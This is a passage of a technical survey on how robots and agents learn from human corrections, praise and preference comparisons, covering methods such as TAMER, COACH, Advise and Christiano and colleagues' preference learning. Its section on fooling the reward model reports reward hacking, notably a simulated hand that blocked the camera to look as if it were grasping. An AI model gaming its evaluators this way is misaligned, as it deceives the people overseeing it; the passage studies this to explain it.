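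Ten people used the arrow keys to teach two simulated cars, which steered from images, in 20-minute sessions. An earlier form of D-COACH needed a set of demonstrations first, and learning from corrections alone saved about 45 per cent of the teacher's time on one task and over 80 per cent on the other. An experienced teacher also taught a small real robot to drive along a road in six minutes. In separate tests with a simulated teacher, an ordinary reinforcement learner made no noticeable progress in 20 minutes, although such learners usually need far more practice.

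### A teacher worse than the learner could become

An agent that copies its teacher perfectly performs only as well as the teacher. DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the teacher's performance, and matching the teacher's feature totals has the same limit. This matters for robots because people often handle them clumsily when demonstrating a task.

Suppose the arm's return is −(v − 3)², where v is its speed, so the best speed is 3. A person who finds the arm awkward demonstrates a speed of 1, and an agent that copies the demonstration perfectly also moves at 1. Some systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning by penalising the learner for departing from the demonstration. If the penalty is (v − 1)², the learner maximises −(v − 3)² − (v − 1)² and settles at a speed of 2, however long it trains.

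Luo, Wang and colleagues tested such a penalty on the cable task. ReF-HIL normally lets the robot choose freely among actions similar to those people have taken and penalises only actions outside that range. After about 70 minutes, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when they added a penalty for any departure from the learned human policy. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The permitted range can also limit a robot's performance. If the range ended at a speed of 2.5, the arm in the example would go no faster. On the gear task, removing the limit raised success from 95 to 100 per cent.

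HIL-SERL does not penalize a robot for moving differently from its teacher. Its robots finished their tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Discounting makes later rewards count less, so a robot gets more reward if it leaves out its teacher's hesitations.

Hesitation is a bigger problem on a humanoid robot, where the person has to match their whole body to the robot's pose before they can help. *ROVE* (2026) reports that even skilled operators often pull back or pause when they take over. HG-DAgger, which copied these movements, did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. ROVE instead estimates how well things can go from each state by giving more weight to better outcomes. For example, if half the recoveries from a state score 0 and half score 10, the average is 5, but the estimate is 9 if outcomes above it count nine times as much as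 those below it. A hesitant recovery then falls short of the estimate, and the policy learns to favour the better ones. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread into a toaster.

To surpass its teacher, an agent needs a measure of success besides the teacher's guidance. Cai and colleagues' car had no reward of its own, and it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the human driver. A separate reward lets an agent do better than its teacher, but only at what that reward measures.

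## Praise and criticism, and what they mean

A teacher who gives evaluative feedback only has to say "good" or "no", so the designer has to work out what the word means. Suppose the robot arm carries the mug past the laptop, low and level, and the teacher says "good". The designer could treat the word as a reward that the arm should collect as often as possible, as a label for how good that action is in that position, as evidence about the right action from a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes, or as a comment that the arm has just done better than usual. Researchers have built learners on all four interpretations, and feedback that teaches one learner can mislead another.

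### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest approach is to use the teacher's feedback as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues did this in *Cobot*, with a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, bringing up politics, remarking on how quiet the room was or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people announce that they agree with some statement. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted a virtual hug as weak praise and a virtual spanking as weak criticism.

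Cobot learned a separate policy for each person and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that the people who trained it most would not dominate. Between May and October 2000, it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Of those people, 218 gave 20 signals or fewer, which was too little to teach it anything, so their policies stayed close to random choice. But "User M" gave 594 and clearly preferred roll calls, which Cobot learned to choose for that person 99 per cent of the time. For "User S", who gave 69, it chose comments about the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

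Cobot's average reward fell over time, although a working reinforcement learner should earn more. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people grew tired of its routines and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. A learner that takes praise literally as its reward can't distinguish silence from satisfied users from a loss of interest, because both give it zero reward.

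Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found a different mismatch when they asked people to teach a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot was a Q-learner, which added the teacher's rewards to the task's own and credited them to its past actions. But people also gave rewards to steer what the robot did next. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray in front of the robot, although it had never handled that object. They presumably wanted the robot to use that object next.

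Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate way to give guidance, and a second group of users got significantly better results on several measures. An earlier article by Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) describes two further changes, which made the robot's learning more visible to the teacher and made the robot respond to errors. In one version, the robot responded to criticism by undoing its last action as well as lowering that action's value. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal add in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people changed how they taught as they worked out how the robot learned. These teachers' signals changed during learning, although a reward function is supposed to stay the same while the agent learns.

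An agent that maximises praise can also get stuck in the same kind of loop as one with a badly designed bonus. Suppose a teacher gives +1 whenever the arm levels the mug, −0.5 whenever it tilts the mug again, and +1 when it sets the mug down, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, levelling the mug and setting it down returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Alternately levelling and tilting it forever returns about 2.9. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops "positive reward cycles" and note that earlier researchers often ran into them.

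In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used a small version of the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog earns 500 points for crossing a road and loses 1 point at every time step. A program acted as the teacher and called each move right or wrong. When the feedback was rare or unreliable and "right" was worth more than 1 point, the frog could go round in circles indefinitely, so the researchers had to keep the bonus at 1. The threshold probably comes from the time penalty, because a bonus above 1 point lets the frog gain points by wandering. Potential-based bonuses rule out such loops, but people's spontaneous praise rarely has that form.

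### Praise as a label on the last action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid loops by never adding up praise. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that the teacher has already considered the long-term consequences. A draughts teacher, for example, may say "no" to a move that loses no pieces now but will lose the game much later. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out returns. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's signal for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Once the mug is level, a TAMER agent compares +1 for setting it down with −0.5 for tilting it, and sets it down.

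At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the teacher has given a signal h since the last step.
2. If so, it calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for its previous action and adjusts the model to make the error smaller. If not, it leaves the model alone, because the teacher may be distracted or satisfied.
3. It observes the new state, predicts the teacher's signal for every available action and takes the best one.

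The agent never explores at random. If it chooses badly, criticism lowers the feedback it predicts for that action until another action looks better. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, but they note that it would fail if the teacher didn't know about some good actions. When Knox and colleagues tried predicting feedback from the state alone, rather than from the state and action together, the agents learned almost nothing, perhaps because a teacher would have to rank all the states correctly, not just the few actions available in each.

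In a fast task, the agent has usually moved on by the time the teacher reacts. TAMER therefore shares the credit for each signal among recent actions, according to the probability that the teacher was responding to each one. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the teacher's delay was equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

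Suppose the teacher presses a key at the end of an action. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently to fall within the 0.4-second window, so it gets no credit. The one before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago and covers 0.1 seconds of the window, so it gets 25 per cent. The two before that lie entirely inside the window and get 37.5 per cent each. The agent compares the key press with the average of its predictions for these three actions, weighted by their shares, and corrects its model in the same proportions.

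Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, where each placement of a piece was one action and no delay window was needed. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. The best comparable learner that updated after every action took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually did far better. One averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games and another 348,895 after 5,000, but they learned nothing in the first 500. The TAMER agents had no other source of reward, so they could not improve without their trainers' feedback. Most of the trainers stopped giving it by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

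Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, and Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the version tuned to learn within 3 episodes. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes, but only for the first five, after which the two were about equal. The agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

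These agents relied on simple models and features the researchers had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced both with a neural network that predicts feedback from images of the screen. To reduce what the network had to learn from the teacher, they first trained part of it to compress images from random play into 100 numbers. They also stored every piece of feedback, about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session, and trained on each one many times.

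Nine people used Deep TAMER to teach agents the Atari game Bowling. After seven minutes, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers, and after 15 minutes they scored higher than a professional game tester. Six of the nine trained an agent that played better than they did. It is easier to see that a ball has missed the pins than to aim one, so a teacher can recognise better play than they can demonstrate. Agents with the original, simpler TAMER model learned nothing useful in the same time.

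The bowling trainers also reacted much later than the drivers of the mountain car. They tended to wait for the pins to fall, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that caused the result. The agents learned better with a delay window that ran to 4 seconds than with a curve based on human reaction times. The window gives more than half of the credit to events more than 2 seconds old, while the curve gives them less than 2 per cent. A teacher's delay therefore depends on when the result becomes visible as well as how fast the teacher presses a key. A designer who relies on reaction times alone will credit the feedback to frames in which the ball was just rolling.

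### Praise as evidence about the right action

TAMER has no explicit way to represent how reliable its teacher is. If someone presses the wrong key, the agent learns the wrong label until more feedback corrects it. Griffith and colleagues instead treat each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their method, Advise, assumes that a piece of feedback is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of times the teacher has called an action right, minus the number of times they have called it wrong, the probability that the action is right is

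C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

Suppose C is 0.8 and the teacher's approvals of the low detour outnumber their disapprovals by two. The probability that the detour is right is then 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4, so the order doesn't matter and a mistake cancels out one correct answer. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the feedback changes nothing.

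The agent also learns from the task's own reward, which gives it a second probability for each action. Advise multiplies this by the probability from the teacher's feedback, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the arm can only pass low or high, and its own experience gives the low route a probability of 0.2. Multiplying by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.188 for low and 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 for high, so the arm now passes low with a probability of about 0.8. If it keeps having accidents on the low route, its own evidence can eventually outweigh the teacher's.

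Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with adding the feedback to the reward, and measured how much of the possible improvement over an unaided learner each method achieved. With perfect feedback on every move, Advise achieved 77 per cent in Pac-Man and 45 per cent in Frogger, compared with 54 and 11 per cent for the other method. When the teacher responded to only half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise achieved 22 per cent in Frogger, compared with 5 for the other method, but only 13 per cent in Pac-Man, compared with 17.

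The other methods needed several settings, which the researchers tuned by hand and which stopped working well when the game got bigger. Advise needs only an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent using an estimate of 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because an agent that treats its teacher as infallible may never recover from a mistake if feedback is rare.

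A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that counting labels still converts feedback into values, which Advise is supposed to avoid. In a sense it does, since Δ is a number that rises with praise, but Advise never adds up these numbers along a path. An arm that keeps levelling and tilting the mug becomes more certain that it should level a tilted mug, but this gives it no reason to tilt the mug.

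However, the tests left out two difficulties that come with human teachers. The program playing the teacher always made clear which action its feedback was about, and it never changed its opinion of an action. If a person praises the high detour five times early on, then criticises it twice once the arm has learned a better route, Advise calculates Δ = 3. With C = 0.8, it gives the high detour a 98 per cent probability of being right, even though the person now disapproves of it.

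### Praise as a comment on current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people change their minds in this way. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares. Others had an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, or a "good" dog that took the best route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

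Each dog followed a fixed script. It walked to the goal twice in its usual way, then took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that last walk, which was identical for everyone.

| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise, so the same action could receive either response. Knox and colleagues had predicted this from everyday teaching, where students in their last year of school are no longer rewarded for knowing long division.

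MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage, which compares an action with the policy's average behaviour. They add that good animal trainers teach similarly, giving more feedback for bigger improvements and less for a good action as it becomes routine, so they don't have to praise it forever.

The experiment is better evidence against fixed labels than for the advantage. If people's feedback had matched the advantage, a dog that repeated its "alright" behaviour would have received zero, because the step was what it usually did. The harshest feedback would have gone to the good dog that got worse. Instead, the dog that repeated its behaviour received −18.3 and the one that got worse received −10.8, although the difference was not statistically significant. People may have compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's habits, and punished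 the dog for not improving. Individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

The decline in feedback over time does not settle whether feedback expresses an advantage either. Cobot's users gave less feedback as the program learned, which fits that view, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that people may just get tired. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) saw feedback decline both with a learner that assumes advantages and with Deep TAMER, which assumes fixed labels. In both cases, the trainers had less to correct as the agents improved.

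### Replacing the critic with a person

An actor-critic learner has a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of state values, called the critic. After each action, the learner uses the critic to calculate how much better or worse the result was than expected, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. On average, this difference equals the action's advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a teacher's feedback resembles the advantage, the learner can use it directly and do without a critic. They called their method COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. D-COACH, the method for "more" and "less", grew out of a different method that is also called COACH.

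After feedback f on an action a in state s, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the agent from reinforcing some actions more just because it takes them more often.

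Suppose the arm scores the low and high routes and converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each, which start at 0.5. With α = 0.2, one "good" (f = 1) for passing low adds 0.1 to the low route's score and subtracts 0.1 from the high route's, which raises the probability of passing low to 0.55. If the feedback equals the advantage, such changes improve the expected return on average, and the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it further.

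On a robot, COACH applies feedback to what the agent was doing a moment earlier and, with gradually decreasing weight, to older actions. MacGlashan and colleagues tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller whose buttons gave +1, +4 or −1. With +1 and −1, an action lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. With +4, it took nearly four minutes to lose half, so this button rewarded everything the robot had done since training began.

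The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- following a ball
- approaching a distant ball and backing away from a near one
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder

To teach the last behaviour, going to the cylinder, the trainer first got the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It can't reward a long sequence of actions, and it tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones.

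A separate test shows how the forgetting happens. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still when the ball was present, and then taught the robot to move forward when only the cylinder was present. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it began to move forward.

Suppose TAMER has learned to predict a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer then gives a reward of 1 for staying, an update 60 per cent of the way towards 1 lowers that prediction to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, so TAMER now rates moving forward higher. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying, however weak, makes staying more likely. But the comparison favoured COACH, because the trainer had helped to design it and deliberately used the strategies it supports. A teacher who always gave the same reward for the same action would not have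 triggered TAMER's mistake.

Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to a larger neural network, called Deep COACH, that learned from images in the video game Minecraft. Two of the researchers taught it to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room clockwise, with fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training each time. Patrolling is hard to teach by adding up rewards because, as they point out, an agent rewarded at each corner and penalized for crossing the middle would just stay in one corner. Deep COACH learned to patrol, while Deep TAMER kept stopping along the way. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned, but Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates, and Deep TAMER sometimes never did.

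Deep COACH stores old feedback and replays it, so its memory can go out of date, like D-COACH's memory of corrections. Deep COACH adjusts for how much more or less likely the stored action has become, but it can't adjust the feedback itself, so an old "good" still counts as "good" even if the same teacher would now say "no".

### When the teacher gives a different kind of signal

A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a person will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore asked what COACH would learn if the feedback were the immediate reward for each action, a label of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or the advantage. They conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy under all three, but their detailed analysis supports this only for rewards and labels. For advantages, they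 accept the original argument that COACH should converge.

COACH can choose the wrong action when its feedback consists of rewards, because it ignores the discount factor γ. In one example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH goes left because it adds the rewards without discounting and gets 14.

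Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and gives all earlier actions in the episode full weight. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, E-COACH learned well from all three, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages. TAMER's poor result with rewards is unsurprising, since it is designed to seek the best immediate signal on the assumption that the teacher has already taken long-term consequences into account.

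The guarantee has a practical drawback. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, feedback given 100 steps into an episode has almost no weight. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds reaches that point in a little over three seconds, and the teacher then has hardly any influence until the next episode. A discount factor closer to 1 would slow this decline.

The proof for right-or-wrong labels also assumes that an agent that always acts correctly keeps collecting 1s forever. In a task that ends at the goal, it doesn't, so looping can again earn more than finishing. If the arm is two correct moves from the table and γ is 0.9, finishing returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Endlessly making the first move and undoing it, with a label of 0 for each undo, returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3.

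Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people do not usually teach with immediate rewards, so the case where COACH most clearly fails may be uncommon. Feedback that matches the advantage exactly is probably uncommon too, because the advantage depends on the agent's action probabilities, which the teacher can't see. Deep COACH makes these probabilities even harder to guess by always taking the most probable action. Arumugam and colleagues designed it this way because people find it hard to judge an agent that keeps switching between actions at random.

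An arm that gives the low route a probability of 0.51 then looks exactly like one that gives it 0.99, so the teacher sees faultless behaviour from either and stops giving feedback. With the same step size as before, a single mistaken "no" would reduce 0.51 to about 0.46 and send the first arm along the high route, while the second would keep taking the low route.

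## Comparisons between two behaviours

When a teacher calls an action "good", they are judging it against some standard, such as the best route or what the agent did last time, and the designer has to guess which. A comparison shows the teacher both behaviours, so they don't have to remember how they rated earlier ones.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. They base this on their experience of collecting feedback and give no measurements. Zhu and colleagues also write that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but one of the three papers they cite for this is the 2017 paper.

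Christiano and colleagues tested whether it is easier to learn from the total reward of each clip or from a comparison showing only which of two clips had the higher total. A program supplied both signals, using the true rewards. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, although the totals contain more information. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither signal was consistently better.

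A comparison doesn't show how much better one behaviour was, or why. If an agent carries a mug without spilling in one behaviour and spills a drop in the other, the teacher gives the same answer as if the agent had spilled the whole mug on the laptop. If the teacher prefers a behaviour where the agent moves the mug slowly and holds it high to one where it moves the mug fast and holds it low, they may care about the speed, the height or both.

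### Turning choices into rewards

The usual way to recover "how much" relies on people being inconsistent. They pick the worse option more often when the two are close, so the rate of such choices is evidence about the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Yang and colleagues applied to sentences, makes this exact. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of two segments, the probability that the person prefers the first is

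exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

With sums of 3 and 2, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73 per cent. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 also give 73 per cent. A gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To learn a reward, a program works backwards from the person's answers. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to each step of both segments. The program adds up the rewards for each segment, uses the totals to calculate the probability of the answer the person gave, and adjusts the network to raise that probability. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. If the person picks a segment that the model gave a 73 per cent chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31. If they pick the other one, the loss is 1.31,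 and the network changes more.

The formula doesn't account well for careless slips. At a reward gap of 5, it predicts a wrong answer about once in 150 comparisons, but people press the wrong button more often than that, however obvious the choice is. One slip on an obvious pair can then make the two estimated rewards much closer. Christiano and colleagues so assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent. Their network gives a single estimate of each reward, whereas a Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty in each person's utilities.

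### The first preference learners

Teachers can compare two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole runs, called trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, notes that comparing actions is demanding if the teacher has to foresee their long-term results. Teachers most commonly compare trajectories, where they can see the results.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observed in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that numerical rewards are unavailable or arbitrary in many fields. For a program that chooses drug doses, someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for a patient's death. Their learner ranks actions instead. It tries each action in a state, follows its current policy to the end and compares the outcomes. It then learns to predict these rankings, and the top-ranked actions make up the next policy.

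*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody knows what to reward a single robot for. In the method the same researchers had introduced a year earlier, the robot shows a run and an expert judges whether it beats the best run so far. The program then updates its estimate of what the expert likes and chooses another policy to show. The program describes each run by the share of time the robot spends in each cluster of sensor and motor readings, and it learns a weight for each cluster, so nobody needs to know beforehand which features matter.

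APRIL adds a better way of choosing the next run to show. In two simulated tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, it matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds for the car and two for the drug, but it began with an expert's demonstration. A program acted as the expert in both tasks and always applied the same rule, so the count of 15 doesn't account for human mistakes.

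Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, asked for comparisons of short segments instead of whole runs. According to Christiano and colleagues, the method assumed that the program could start both segments from the same state, and that the teacher preferred whichever was closer to some ideal policy. The feedback was also synthetic, generated by the same model of the teacher that the learner used.

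### Nine hundred comparisons and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks, with three processes running at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses one, calls them equally good or says that they can't compare them.
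3. The program trains the reward model on all the answers so far, ignoring pairs that the person couldn't compare.

The agent gets a predicted reward at every step, but the person sees less than 1 per cent of what it does. The program trains several reward models and has the person compare pairs for which the models' predictions differ.

To test the method, the researchers hid the true reward of some standard tasks from the agent and used it only to score the agent's performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds for each comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program from the true reward, the agent did slightly better than with the reward itself. A learned reward can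 give credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, much as a good potential does.

People's answers were typically between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. They were more useful than the program's for a simulated robot called Ant, because people were told to favour clips in which it was standing upright, and this hint helped.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Training on people's answers often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer answers from the program. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat the standard learner. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences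 are weak evidence.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Unlike tasks where an existing reward is hidden from the agent, the backflip had no reward to begin with. It would be hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and even harder to demonstrate the move by controlling a one-legged robot. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result from video.

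Developers later applied the method to large language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as arguably the method's most influential use.

### Fooling the reward model, and fooling the person

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. The remedy is to keep asking for comparisons during training, since a person who sees the endless rally can prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

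Asking for more comparisons doesn't help if the behaviour misleads the person judging it. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model had correctly learned what the judges would approve of, but the judges were wrong. OpenAI solved this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

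A milder version of the problem affects anything a clip doesn't show. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torques on a screen. A real arm trained on the same clips might learn a carrying motion that looks graceful but strains its joints, and people wouldn't detect the strain however many clips they honestly compared.

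Demonstrations can supply some of what comparisons miss. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents with both on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Without seeing the score, the agents beat an imitation learner on seven games and played better than people on two. The researchers still found cases of reward hacking.

### Fewer questions

An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person can't tell which of two such movements is closer to walking. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the agent practise before the teacher makes any comparisons, which gives the teacher varied movements to compare. During this stage, the agent is rewarded only for novelty, measured by how far each new state is from the most similar states it has already visited.

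PEBBLE also wastes less experience. Whenever the reward model changes, the rewards attached to old experience become out of date. Christiano and colleagues therefore used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, whereas PEBBLE keeps all its experience and recalculates the old rewards with the newest model. With 1,400 answers from an error-free program, PEBBLE matched a learner that had the true reward on simulated running and walking tasks. A version of the 2017 method did worse than the same kind of learner given the true reward, even with at least as many answers as PEBBLE.

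The researchers themselves also taught agents behaviours that the standard tasks don't reward.

| Behaviour | Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 |
| A "half-cheetah" robot moves forward on one leg | Christiano and colleagues | 800 |
| A car keeps level with the traffic in Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | About 1,300 |
| Hopper does a backflip | PEBBLE | 50 |
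| A cart swings a pole | PEBBLE | 50 |
| A four-legged robot waves a front leg | PEBBLE | 200 |
| A walking robot uses both legs | PEBBLE | 200 |

The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip is impressive. However, the teachers were different people who knew how their own learner worked, and neither team scored the flips. In the last row, comparisons corrected a fault in a hand-written reward. With the standard reward for walking, the robot earned the maximum score while using only one leg.

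### Teachers that make mistakes

Zhu and colleagues point out that most research on preferences in robotics uses a program in place of people, because people are expensive. Such a program usually picks the segment with the higher true reward every time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of less perfect teachers:

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with more reward |
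| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither segment is good enough |
| Equal | Calls two segments equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

In tests on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE and the 2017 method learned fairly well from correct answers and often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the hardest walker, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the oracle. This is probably because an oracle that has to choose between two nearly identical segments reports a clear preference where there is almost none. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for unreliable answers, uses several of the same simulated teachers.

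Of the six teachers, only the myopic one errs in a consistent direction. Its discount of 0.9 per step means that an event 22 steps before the end counts for a tenth as much as the final step, so it consistently gives little weight to an early spill. The 10 per cent of wrong answers fall at random and partly cancel out as data accumulates. The judges of the grasping hand made the same mistake each time, and none of the six teachers imitates that kind of error.

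### Judging the result or judging the decisions

All these methods assume that people add up the rewards within each segment. Suppose the robot arm loses 1 point for each step until the mug reaches the table, and the arm starts three steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the table and ends one step away. In another it takes two steps away from the table and ends five steps away. Almost anyone would choose the first clip, but both have a summed reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen.

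Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. For each action, this is the optimal advantage with the sign reversed. When actions have predictable results, the total simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)],

where V* is the optimal state value. In this task, V* is just minus the number of steps left. The clip that approaches the table has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the clip that retreats has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Putting the gap of 4 into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the person prefers the approach.

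The two models also differ in how they handle luck. If the arm swings a full mug across the laptop and happens not to spill, the clip may have more reward than a careful detour. Under the regret model, the swing is still a bad decision, just as buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even for the winner. Wilson and colleagues had earlier made a similar assumption, that teachers prefer whichever behaviour is closest to an ideal policy.

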